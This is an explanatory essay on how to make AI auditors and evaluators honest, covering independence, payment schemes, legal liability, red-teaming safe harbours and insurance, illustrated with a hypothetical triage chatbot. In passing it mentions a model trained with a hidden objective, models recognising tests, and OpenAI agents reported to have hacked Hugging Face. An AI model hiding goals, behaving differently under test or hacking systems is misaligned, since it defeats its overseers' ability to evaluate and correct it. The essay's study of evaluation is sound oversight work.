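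| Federal draft | CAISI | Independence and an adequate plan for every category of catastrophic risk | CAISI reviews reports and can order new audits | Deception, lost independence, outdated methods or failures in verified models |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues) | An accreditation programme set up by the field | Tiers and specialities | A non-profit modelled on the PCAOB | The non-profit revokes accreditation |

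California's two laws and the federal draft all ask applicants to describe their methods, but none expressly requires applicants to find faults that the examiner already knows about. Chemical laboratories routinely take tests of this kind, in which an organiser sends every laboratory a sample with known contents and compares the answers. An accreditor could similarly give the doctors' firm a version of Callboard altered to miss emergencies that patients describe in slang, and see whether the firm noticed.

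Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, when it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three found it. The fourth failed, but it could only send the model messages and couldn't see its internal workings or training data. An exam for evaluators should therefore give them only the access that their real clients will allow. Otherwise, firms that can't do the job with that access will pass.

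## Who chooses, pays and admits the evaluator

An evaluation firm could pass the strictest exam and still write a flattering report about the developer that pays it. People who rely on the report need to know how independent the firm is, and it can lack independence in several ways. The developer may own part of the firm or supply most of its income. The developer may also choose the firm and drop it the following year, or decide what the report covers and how much of it the public can read. The firm's staff may own shares in the developer, want a job there or be married to someone who works there. Even an independent firm will learn very little if the developer denies it access.

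Two of the best-known evaluators have taken opposite positions on money. Apollo Research tests AI models for dangerous behaviour and generally charges a market rate. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result and keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer away from that developer's evaluation. METR relies mainly on donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers, though it uses a lot of free model time from the companies. AVERI, the institute that Miles Brundage founded to promote audits, has accepted donations from such employees as part of the $7.5 million it raised, according to The Decoder. Those gifts matter less than they would at METR because AVERI doesn't carry out audits itself.

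| | Apollo Research | METR | A university researcher with an ordinary customer account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Takes no investment from organisations it evaluates | Non-profit | University |
| Income | Fees from clients | Donations, a small EU contract and free model time | Salary and grants |
| Choice of evaluator | The client | The developer, if the work needs inside access | The researcher |
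| Control of the report | Refuses work that would misrepresent its results | METR writes it, but companies can hold back non-public evidence | The researcher |
| Personal ties | Staff with a financial interest step aside | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest | Varies |
| Access | Depends on the contract | Sometimes internal models, records and staff | The same as any customer |

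The university researcher has the most freedom and the worst view, and most outside evaluators see no more.

### How a lenient auditor wins business

A lenient evaluator can win clients from a strict one without anyone offering a bribe or even asking for a good report. Suppose 40 companies sell products like Callboard, and two firms test them for £60,000 per product. Each firm starts with 20 clients, five of which have products that miss too many emergencies. The strict firm fails its five bad products, while the lenient firm passes everything. If the five companies that failed switch firms, the strict firm has 15 clients and an income of £900,000 in the second year, and the lenient firm has 25 clients and £1.5 million. If another quarter of the strict firm's clients then fail and leave, the split becomes about 11 to 29.

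The lenient firm can also cut its prices, because it knows what its report will conclude and so has no reason to pay doctors to check the answers.

The threat of exposure discourages this only if the firm has enough to lose. A client that brings in £20,000 of profit a year and stays for five years is worth £100,000. If there is a one-in-20 chance that anyone discovers the bad report, exposure would have to cost the firm more than £2 million to make leniency unprofitable. A firm that tests Callboard probably doesn't face a loss on that scale.

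### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, highly polluting factories there had been required to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured what came out of the chimneys and drains, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator.

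Under the scheme, audit teams had to requalify every two years and could take on at most 15 factories a year, and the regulator could bar auditors who cheated. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The study covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly picked about half of them for a new arrangement with four parts:

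- Each factory had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned to it at random.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, typically within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

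The researchers also had the colleges back-check factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of those factories met the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' readings. An auditor who makes up a number has good reason to choose one that passes without looking suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit.

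The new arrangement cut these false passes by about 80 per cent. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from using better auditors. In Gujarat, at least, better incentives overcame most of the bias, although Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who doubted that auditors could stay impartial once they were deeply involved in a client's interests. Some bias remained under the new system, where 39 per cent of the auditors' particle readings fell in the suspicious band, compared with 14 per cent of the colleges' readings.

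About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The size of this effect is less certain than the effect on honesty. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest readings.

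The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest factories did nearly all the cleaning up. Honest audits mattered where the regulator was likely to act on them, and it was most likely to act against these factories. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

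The trial tested these changes as a package, so it can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, and only at factories in the new system, which suggests the bonus mattered. But the parts probably depend on each other. An auditor whom nobody checks can take higher pay and still invent the readings. If factories choose their auditors, back-checks are weaker, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work. A policymaker who copied only the central fund would be relying on an arrangement the trial didn't test.

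Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the package cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions, and that two years may be too short to see problems such as back-checkers colluding with auditors.

In a back-check of products like Callboard, a second firm would test them again with new patient messages. Testing all 40 products costs £2.4 million, and retesting eight of them would add £480,000. But a back-check catches only dishonest or careless measurement. If both firms use tidy messages that no frightened patient would write, their results will agree and both be wrong. There are so few frontier developers that checking a fifth of their six audits would mean about one check a year, and the second team would need the same access to secret models as the first.

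### Credit ratings and competition

Credit ratings are a discouraging precedent for relying on more competition among evaluators, which might seem simpler than these arrangements. A rating agency judges how likely a company is to repay its bonds, and the company pays for the rating while investors read it free. Agencies used to charge investors, and the switch in the early 1970s coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying. A surgery that bought a private report on Callboard could forward it to every other surgery even more easily than an investor could photocopy a rating.

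Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied how Moody's and Standard & Poor's responded to competition from a third agency, Fitch. In a typical industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn used those differences to study the effect of competition.

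Their ratings became more favorable and less informative. Where Fitch's share was low, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch's share was high. Those figures come from one of several ways of analyzing the data, but ratings also became a poorer guide to the interest rates that investors demanded.

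This wasn't a randomised trial, and Fitch might have grown fastest in industries where defaults were hard to predict. But Becker and Milbourn found that ordinary accounting figures predicted defaults just as well where Fitch grew most as they did elsewhere. They think reputation is the most likely explanation. An agency gives up some business today by being strict because it expects its good name to bring in profits later. Competition shrinks those later profits, so the agency has less reason to be strict. That incentive was already weak, because it may take ten or 20 years to find out whether a bond's rating was right.

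The result may not carry over to every market. The study covers ordinary company bonds, not the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis, and Becker and Milbourn cite other research in which a second agency improved the ratings of insurance companies. But AI evaluation shares the features that seem to have caused the trouble. The company being evaluated usually picks the evaluator, and mistakes can take a long time to surface or never surface. Supporters of a large evaluation industry, who often want many competing firms, should first decide who will choose among them.

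### Taking the choice away from the developer

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, September 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposed a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. AI companies would opt in and pay it fees, which would also support new auditing firms. The proposal combines accreditation with two parts of the Gujarat package, central payment and outside assignment.

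The weakness of an opt-in clearinghouse is that a developer that expects a bad report can stay out, and one that gets a bad report can stop paying. Even compulsory schemes struggle to get everyone to take part. In Gujarat, about three in ten factories submitted no audit in a given year, and there are signs that especially dirty ones were among them. An opt-in clearinghouse would need a large customer or an insurer to insist on its audits, or a law requiring developers to use it. The Illinois law makes large developers buy an audit but lets them pick the auditor.

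Garcia and Siegel Singh worry that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. They conclude that private auditors should do the work under federal oversight. But a federal clearinghouse could come under the same influence, and an official could steer a favoured company towards a lenient auditor. Choosing auditors at random from a qualified list, as the researchers did in Gujarat, would make that harder.

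A pooled fund could operate outside government. In Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, an independent non-profit runs the fund with advice from companies and civil society. The non-profit would define who counts as an independent assessor, for example by requiring a record of red teaming and good security. Having an independent administrator would also ease antitrust worries about competitors pooling their money. However, companies would help write the criteria, and if contributions were voluntary, they could threaten to leave the fund. A compulsory levy, like the one that funds the PCAOB, removes that threat. Donations remove it too, but the evaluator then has to keep its donors happy.

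Requiring developers to change evaluators periodically is the cheapest option and probably the weakest by itself. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission backed compulsory rotation of company auditors during the debate over the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but Congress left it out. Gujarat already barred audit firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, but false reports were still widespread because the factory also chose the replacement. Rotation also wastes knowledge, since an evaluator may need months to understand how a developer trains and monitors its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when the work is that complicated. A three-year term that the developer can't cut short would probably protect an evaluator better than compulsory rotation.

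### Evaluators inside the company

Some of the largest developers have offered a different arrangement, in which outside evaluators work inside the company. After several of their leaders called for it, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September. They include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, along with the heads of several organisations that could do the work. They want at least these five conditions:

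- Developers don't own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings.
- Each developer admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators can disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak directly to the company's board.
- Developers don't retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive a dispute.
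- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

These terms are much tougher than the White House accord's, but they still let the developer choose and pay its evaluators. A fixed fee protects this year's report, but an evaluator that wants next year's contract has the same reason to be lenient as the firms that test Callboard. The secure funding condition deals with part of this problem, although the letter doesn't specify where the money would come from.

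Embedding may also strengthen personal ties. A Gujarat auditor spent about three days a year at a factory, whereas an embedded evaluator might spend months with the developer's safety team, learn a great deal and become reluctant to embarrass them. Admitting several organisations should help, because they are unlikely all to become close to the same people. The signatories describe embedding as a complement to wider outside scrutiny, including more access for independent researchers.

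### What an evaluator needs to see

A company's most dangerous model may not be the one it has released. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a trial assessment of the risks from AI agents inside the companies that develop them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning that a model writes before it answers. An evaluator can search that reasoning for signs that the model has recognised a test, which the final answer might not show.

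An evaluator also needs access to records and staff. To judge whether a monitoring system works, it must be able to see what the system missed and to question the engineers without a manager present. Otherwise it must take the developer's account on trust. The time and scope it is given matter as much as access. METR and Redwood Research investigated the hack of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Desai warns more generally that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system.

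Long tests of advanced models need a lot of expensive computing power, and the developer controls the supply. Companies give METR free model time voluntarily and could withdraw it. The EU's code of practice makes such access closer to an entitlement. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) notes that developers of models with systemic risks are supposed to give external evaluators free access for testing.

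### Secrets

Developers have good reasons to be careful about admitting evaluators, because a leaked training method could be worth billions of dollars to a rival and a published weakness could help a criminal. Evaluators can reduce these risks with fairly ordinary precautions. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes background checks, six levels of confidentiality and logins that work only from approved devices. Only the researchers on an evaluation can see what an unreleased model writes, and everyone refers to the model by a codename. New staff practise answering awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

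Secrecy also limits what the best-informed people can tell the public. METR tells its staff not to comment on developers based on non-public information. Staff should also avoid sweeping remarks, such as that no company is close to a certain capability, except in official statements. Even saying that METR has no access to a model can reveal something. These rules are sensible, but they mean an evaluator may know that a public claim is misleading and be unable to correct it.

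The details of a non-disclosure agreement therefore matter. Under the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions, a company could remove only material that would harm its intellectual property, its customers, individual privacy, security or public safety, and only within a limited time. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote a private report for each company. According to METR (2026), the companies then decided what METR could disclose from their non-public evidence, but they had no editorial control.

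A dishonest company could still use that power to hide the worst evidence. METR addresses this by telling readers whether the redacted text matters. For its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted version and publicly assessed the redactions. It considered their scope, the reasons for them, whether they struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether they were material. Readers therefore rely on METR's judgement of the redactions instead of Anthropic's. The firm that tests Callboard could do the same if the maker redacted its instructions to the underlying model, which a competitor would want to copy.

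An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill can still criticise that company. METR (2026) concluded in May that part of an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. The criticism evidently didn't end the relationship, because METR has since published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October. But this is a single case, and a developer that wanted gentler treatment might never have invited METR.

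### Is METR too close to the companies?

METR's prominence has made its connections a political issue. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing evaluators too closely tied to the top AI companies. Critics also object to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people who fear that AI could destroy humanity. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face hack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR.

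METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had finished. This answers the complaint about income, but the family connection remains, and readers may reasonably want to know about it when they judge the report. The complaint about effective altruism raises roughly the opposite concern. Friends of the developers might be too lenient, while people who expect a catastrophe might see signs of one in thin evidence. Neither suspicion shows that METR got anything wrong. A critic would have to find a fault in its methods or results, and METR publishes enough of both to make the attempt worthwhile.

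The other defence is that few people can do this work. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community had always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers were well suited to evaluating models. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models, and that METR therefore has to hire people who might otherwise work for those developers.

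The proposed alternatives also have problems. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. A rival would have the skill to evaluate a model and no wish to flatter its developer, but few companies would show a rival an unreleased model. The defence contractor Booz Allen already evaluates AI for clients. Firms like it have fewer links to effective altruism, but they may also want other contracts from the companies they examine.

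A small pool of experts is a good reason to tolerate some ties, but it makes disclosure more important. Financial auditing handles a similar problem with cooling-off periods. US law bars a firm from auditing a listed company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm during the previous year. AI evaluators could adopt a similar rule and extend it to job negotiations and close relatives. If the only expert who understands a system has a conflict of interest, the developer could also admit a second team with different connections and let both publish their conclusions.

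## Liability and insurance

Courts can make careless evaluation expensive, as surprise retests did for careless auditing in Gujarat. If Callboard tells a very sick patient to wait at home, the patient can sue its maker for any resulting injury. A surgery that bought Callboard because of a favourable report may be able to sue the evaluator if the report was careless. A regulator can pursue either company for false safety claims, even if nobody was harmed.

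### What developers owe the people they harm

*Negligence* means failing to take reasonable care and harming someone as a result. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula:

burden of a precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss

Under Judge Learned Hand's test, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Courts seldom have the numbers to calculate this, so they often look at what other companies do. But following custom isn't a complete defence. In 1932 Hand's court held the owner of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to pick up weather warnings, although few tugs carried them at the time. An AI developer could likewise be negligent for skipping a test that none of its rivals ran.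 An injured person would have to persuade a court that a careful company would have run the test, which is much easier if a published standard describes it.

Under *strict liability*, the maker of a defective product pays for the harm it causes, even if the maker was careful. A new EU directive applies this rule to software, including AI, in products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. American law is less settled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product-liability claims over a chatbot that her son had used before his suicide, but the companies settled before a trial. In California, according to the privacy group EPIC, companies that develop, modify or use AI have been unable since January 2026 to defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

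Strict liability gives developers more reason to invent tests than negligence liability does, because they must pay for harm even if they took every precaution a court knows about. They therefore save money by finding faults that no court would have expected them to look for.

### How damages create a testing budget

The amount a company can sensibly spend on a test depends on how much the test reduces the damages it expects to pay:

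expected damages = probability × loss × share actually recovered

Suppose Callboard has a 20 per cent chance each year of causing a serious injury that costs a patient £3 million. The £60,000 test, followed by cheap repairs, would halve that chance.

| Share of the loss that patients recover | Expected damages without the test | Expected damages with the test | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | £600,000 | £300,000 | £300,000 |
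| 50% | £300,000 | £150,000 | £150,000 |
| 20% | £120,000 | £60,000 | £60,000 |
| 10% | £60,000 | £30,000 | £30,000 |

The test pays for itself only if patients recover more than 20 per cent of their losses on average, and they might well recover less. Some families would never learn that software had sorted the message, others couldn't prove that an earlier appointment would have helped, and many would sue only the doctor. Better records of what happens to patients would make claims easier to prove, which would increase the testing budget without any change in the law.

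The formula also fails when the loss is more than the company can pay. If a model had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected loss would be $1 billion. A developer worth $500 billion could pay only a twentieth of the damage, so its expected bill would be $50 million. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed that courts compensate for this gap by awarding extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. That would help only if smaller accidents happened first and courts could tell how close they had come to catastrophe.

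### Ultramares and the auditor's unknown readers

In early 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven certified the balance sheet of Fred Stern & Company, a rubber importer, and gave it 32 copies to show to lenders and others. The balance sheet showed a net worth of about $1 million, but Stern was insolvent, and more than $700,000 that customers supposedly owed it was fictitious. Ultramares, a finance company, made loans to Stern after seeing a copy, and lost the money when Stern went bankrupt the following year. A jury awarded Ultramares about $187,000 for the auditors' negligence.

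New York's highest court threw out that award in 1931. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that one careless slip would expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". A client could sue its auditor for negligence, but a third party like Ultramares had to prove fraud, for instance by showing that the auditors did not genuinely believe what they certified.

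This rule gives the right to sue to the party least likely to complain about a flattering report. Congress partly fixed this in 1933 by letting buyers of newly issued securities sue the accountants who had certified the figures, unless the accountants could show they had investigated reasonably. Many American states have also relaxed the rule for a limited group of readers whom the auditor knew about. In those states, an evaluator that wrote a report on Callboard for 500 named surgeries would be more exposed to lawsuits than one whose report readers happened to find online.

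Ultramares lost only money, and courts are usually more willing to help people who suffer physical injuries. In 1969 a California appeal court let Zayda Hanberry sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped on a kitchen floor in new shoes that carried the magazine's seal of approval. She could sue for negligence even though she had no contract with the publisher, but not under strict liability. A patient whom Callboard injured could try a similar argument against a firm that had certified it.

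### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

The lawsuits over the French company PIP show how hard it is to decide what a certifier should have noticed. PIP filled breast implants with an unauthorised silicone gel from late 2002. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved PIP's quality system and kept renewing that approval until French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010. PIP went into liquidation within weeks, so women who had received the implants looked for someone else who could pay.

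*Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, sets out the evidence against TÜV. In 2004 PIP made about 20,000 of these implants, as many as in the previous three years combined, without buying any of the approved gel. PIP deleted its purchases of the unauthorised gel from its computer records but did not falsify those of the approved gel. TÜV's auditors admitted that they had checked the purchasing department. A surprise visit would also have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the unauthorised gel only when they knew an audit was coming.

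TÜV replied that its auditors would have had to pick out orders for one gel from a long list of materials, allow for stocks and cancelled orders, and compare the total with the number of implants. It argued that it had no duty to do this without signs of a problem, and that PIP's implants ruptured about as often as other makers' until late 2009. In *PIP breast implants* (2023), TÜV Rheinland stresses that it never tested the implants and only certified the quality-management system, as EU law required.

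The courts have disagreed for more than a decade:

- **2013–2018:** A court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay each claimant €3,000, an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015, and the Cour de cassation annulled that reversal in 2018, according to a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of France's parliament.
- **2017:** The EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers have no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. If they have evidence that a device may break the rules, however, they must take all the steps necessary.
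- **2021:** In a separate group of cases, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found TÜV liable. Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) reports that it accepted 13,456 claimants and rejected 6,205 who couldn't show that they had the certified model. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) gives the award as €3,000 each, or about €40 million in total.
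- **February 2023:** The same court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).
- **May 2023:** The Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV had failed in its duty of vigilance but annulled the 2021 award. The Aix court had held TÜV responsible for implants from April 2001, although its auditors should have noticed the missing gel only in November 2004. The case went to the appeal court in Lyon.
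- **2024:** In two more rulings, the Cour de cassation held that a certifier could be liable where surprise or specially prompted inspections could have revealed the defect, as Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, explain. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), the next edition of that legal guide, still cites both rulings.

German courts reached the opposite result. By TÜV's count, they dismissed claims in more than 240 decisions, and courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected lawsuits. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) also says that criminal courts had recognised the company as a victim of PIP's fraud. This is consistent with the French rulings, which found that the auditors PIP lied to had still missed a clue in records they were already checking.

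An auditor of Callboard's management system could face the same problem. Suppose the maker's release log lists 40 updates as having passed the emergency test, but its bills for computing power show that the test ran only three times. Under the French rulings, an auditor who had looked at the bills could hardly defend itself by saying it was hired to check procedures. The cheapest protection is to compare the client's claims with records the client has no reason to fake.

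### Too little liability and too much

Suppose an evaluator makes £20,000 profit on a careful test of Callboard and could make £30,000 more by not paying doctors to check the answers. After a careless test, it has a 5 per cent chance of having to pay £3 million for an injury. After a careful test, the chance is still 1 per cent, because courts sometimes blame the wrong party.

| Most the evaluator can owe | Careful firm's expected profit | Careless firm's expected profit |
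|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £20,000 | £50,000 |
| £1 million | £10,000 | £0 |
| £3 million | –£10,000 | –£100,000 |

A firm with no liability makes more money by being careless. With full liability, even a careful firm loses money, so it must raise its price or leave the market. The £1 million cap works in this example because it makes care profitable, but it could leave the patient £2 million short if Callboard's maker can't pay. Germany has this kind of cap for auditors. Since the Wirecard scandal, the auditor of a listed company has owed at most €16 million for ordinary carelessness.

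US courts long treated credit ratings largely as opinions, which made it hard for investors to sue rating agencies over bad ones. In July 2010 a new law exposed the agencies to lawsuits when sellers of some bonds quoted ratings in their official sale documents. The agencies refused to let sellers quote their ratings. Other rules required the documents for those bonds to include a rating, so sales stalled, and within days the Securities and Exchange Commission suspended the requirement.

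The threat of lawsuits can also make evaluators too pessimistic. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that after the 2010 law, rating agencies gave companies lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and their downgrades gave investors less information. An AI evaluator that feared lawsuits might fail sound products or fill its reports with so many reservations that no doctor's surgery could use them.

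### False claims about safety

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims without waiting for an injury. In 2025 it accused Workado, a software company, of advertising a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate when independent testing had found it 53 per cent accurate on general text. Evaluators can make false claims too. TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, promised to recheck its clients every year. The FTC found more than 1,000 cases in which TRUSTe hadn't done so, and in 2014 the company agreed to pay $200,000.

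In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed two frontier developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, over possible breaches of consumer-protection law, CBS News reported. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and Axios later reported that it had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena is a request for evidence, so it doesn't show that either company misled anyone.

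Such inquiries give a developer a reason to have an outsider check a claim before publishing it. They also give it a reason to publish fewer specific claims, since nobody can disprove a promise to take safety seriously. Laws in California, New York and Illinois limit this by requiring developers to publish specific commitments.

### Should certification protect a developer in court?

A safe harbour protects a company from some liability if it meets stated conditions. The first version of California's SB 813 included a generous one, which the law firm Pillsbury called a "certification shield". A developer would have had an affirmative defence against claims for injury or property damage if an approved private body had certified its AI at the time. Callboard's maker could have used a valid certificate to defeat the patient's claim.

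A later version replaced this defence with a rebuttable presumption, under which the court would have assumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the patient proved otherwise. The bill that passed contained neither protection. According to the final text reproduced by CalMatters, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm. Breaking a standard under the law doesn't by itself create liability.

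Supporters of stronger protection have a reasonable case. An audit that finds faults produces a document that an injured person's lawyer can use, so a developer worried about lawsuits may prefer not to have one. A safe harbour reverses that incentive. Ohio has had one since 2018, which gives companies that follow a recognised cybersecurity framework a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches. Fathom, in its description of independent verification, expects developers to volunteer in return for a trusted signal and "legal clarity", but California's final law offers them very little legal clarity.

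That clarity leaves the patient worse off. If a certificate from a lenient certifier is enough to defeat the patient's claim, neither Callboard's maker nor the surgery has much reason to find a stricter certifier. The maker also has less reason to fix a danger it discovers after certification. Because tests are so unreliable now, California's final wording is the better choice. A presumption could make sense for a narrow risk with a proven test, provided it lapsed when the product changed and patients could sue the certifier for careless work.

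### Protection for people who test without permission

Independent researchers face a different legal risk, because they may have to break a developer's terms of use to test whether a model can be made to do something dangerous. The developer can close their accounts, and hacking or copyright law may apply. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) asks developers to promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find.

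In 2022 the US Justice Department adopted a similar policy for security research, telling prosecutors not to charge good-faith researchers with hacking. Companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts. In 2024 the US Copyright Office turned down a request to exempt research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI, partly because it thought copyright law wasn't the main obstacle.

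Developers worry that criminals would pose as researchers, and the two can look identical in a log of dangerous requests. Testing can also harm bystanders. If a student sent 400 invented emergencies to a surgery's live copy of Callboard, a real patient's message could get lost among them. A sensible safe harbour would therefore protect only testers who use a test account, leave other people's data alone and report serious faults privately before making them public. Developers could give known researchers test accounts in advance, but an independent body should hear appeals so that developers can't refuse accounts to their critics.

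### The argument that insurers will drive evaluation

Insurers could make companies test AI without a new law, as they once did with boilers. The argument has four premises:

- developers and users buy insurance against harm from AI
- insurers can price the risk
- insurers demand good tests before they offer cover or a discount
- those tests reduce losses

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from standard policies, which should create demand for specialist AI cover. Many older policies don't mention AI, so it was unclear whether they covered it. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude injuries and damage connected with generative AI from general liability policies. WR Berkley, a large insurer, had already drafted a broader exclusion for any use of AI in several kinds of professional and management cover. The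 number of businesses that have lost cover depends on how many insurers use these clauses.

Insurers also offer specialist policies for AI. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold cover for AI that underperforms. The Financial Times' *Big Four Firms Race to Develop Audits for AI Products* (2025) noted that some insurers had started to cover losses from faulty tools such as customer-service chatbots. The start-up Armilla launched one such policy with Lloyd's of London underwriters in 2025. For example, if a chatbot gives correct answers 95 per cent of the time when the policy starts and later falls to 85 per cent, the policy may pay for the resulting losses. Someone has to measure the chatbot's initial accuracy, so each policy of this kind creates work for an evaluator.

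Frontier developers are much harder to insure. By late 2025, OpenAI had reportedly arranged up to $300 million of coverage for AI risks. That same year, Anthropic agreed to pay five times as much, $1.5 billion, to settle a single copyright lawsuit by authors.

The doctors who use Callboard may not create much demand for insurance either. In England, a state scheme covers family doctors for negligence in their NHS work, so Callboard's maker is more likely to buy insurance. A hospital group or a law could require the maker to carry it.

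### Pricing a risk with few losses

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 products like Callboard for a year and receives no serious claims. The true risk could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent a year, at 95 per cent confidence. If each claim cost £3 million, the fair price of a policy before expenses would be between zero and £9,000. By the time the insurer had ten years of data, the models inside those products would have changed many times.

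Insurers have entered new markets with little data before, by setting low coverage limits and correcting their prices every year. Cyber insurers did this, and after heavy losses from ransomware around 2020, many began to require basic protections such as a second login step. Partnership on AI expects insurance to increase demand for evaluation eventually, but calls it "not a ready-made lever" because insurers first need a better-developed assurance industry to rely on.

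Shared models create a worse problem, because one fault can trigger many claims at once. An insurer with 10,000 independent policies, each with a 1 per cent chance of a £1 million claim, would expect 100 claims a year and would hardly ever see more than 130. If all 10,000 products used the same model and could only fail together, the average would be the same, but in one year out of 100 the insurer would owe £10 billion. Single faults do cause widespread failures, as in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

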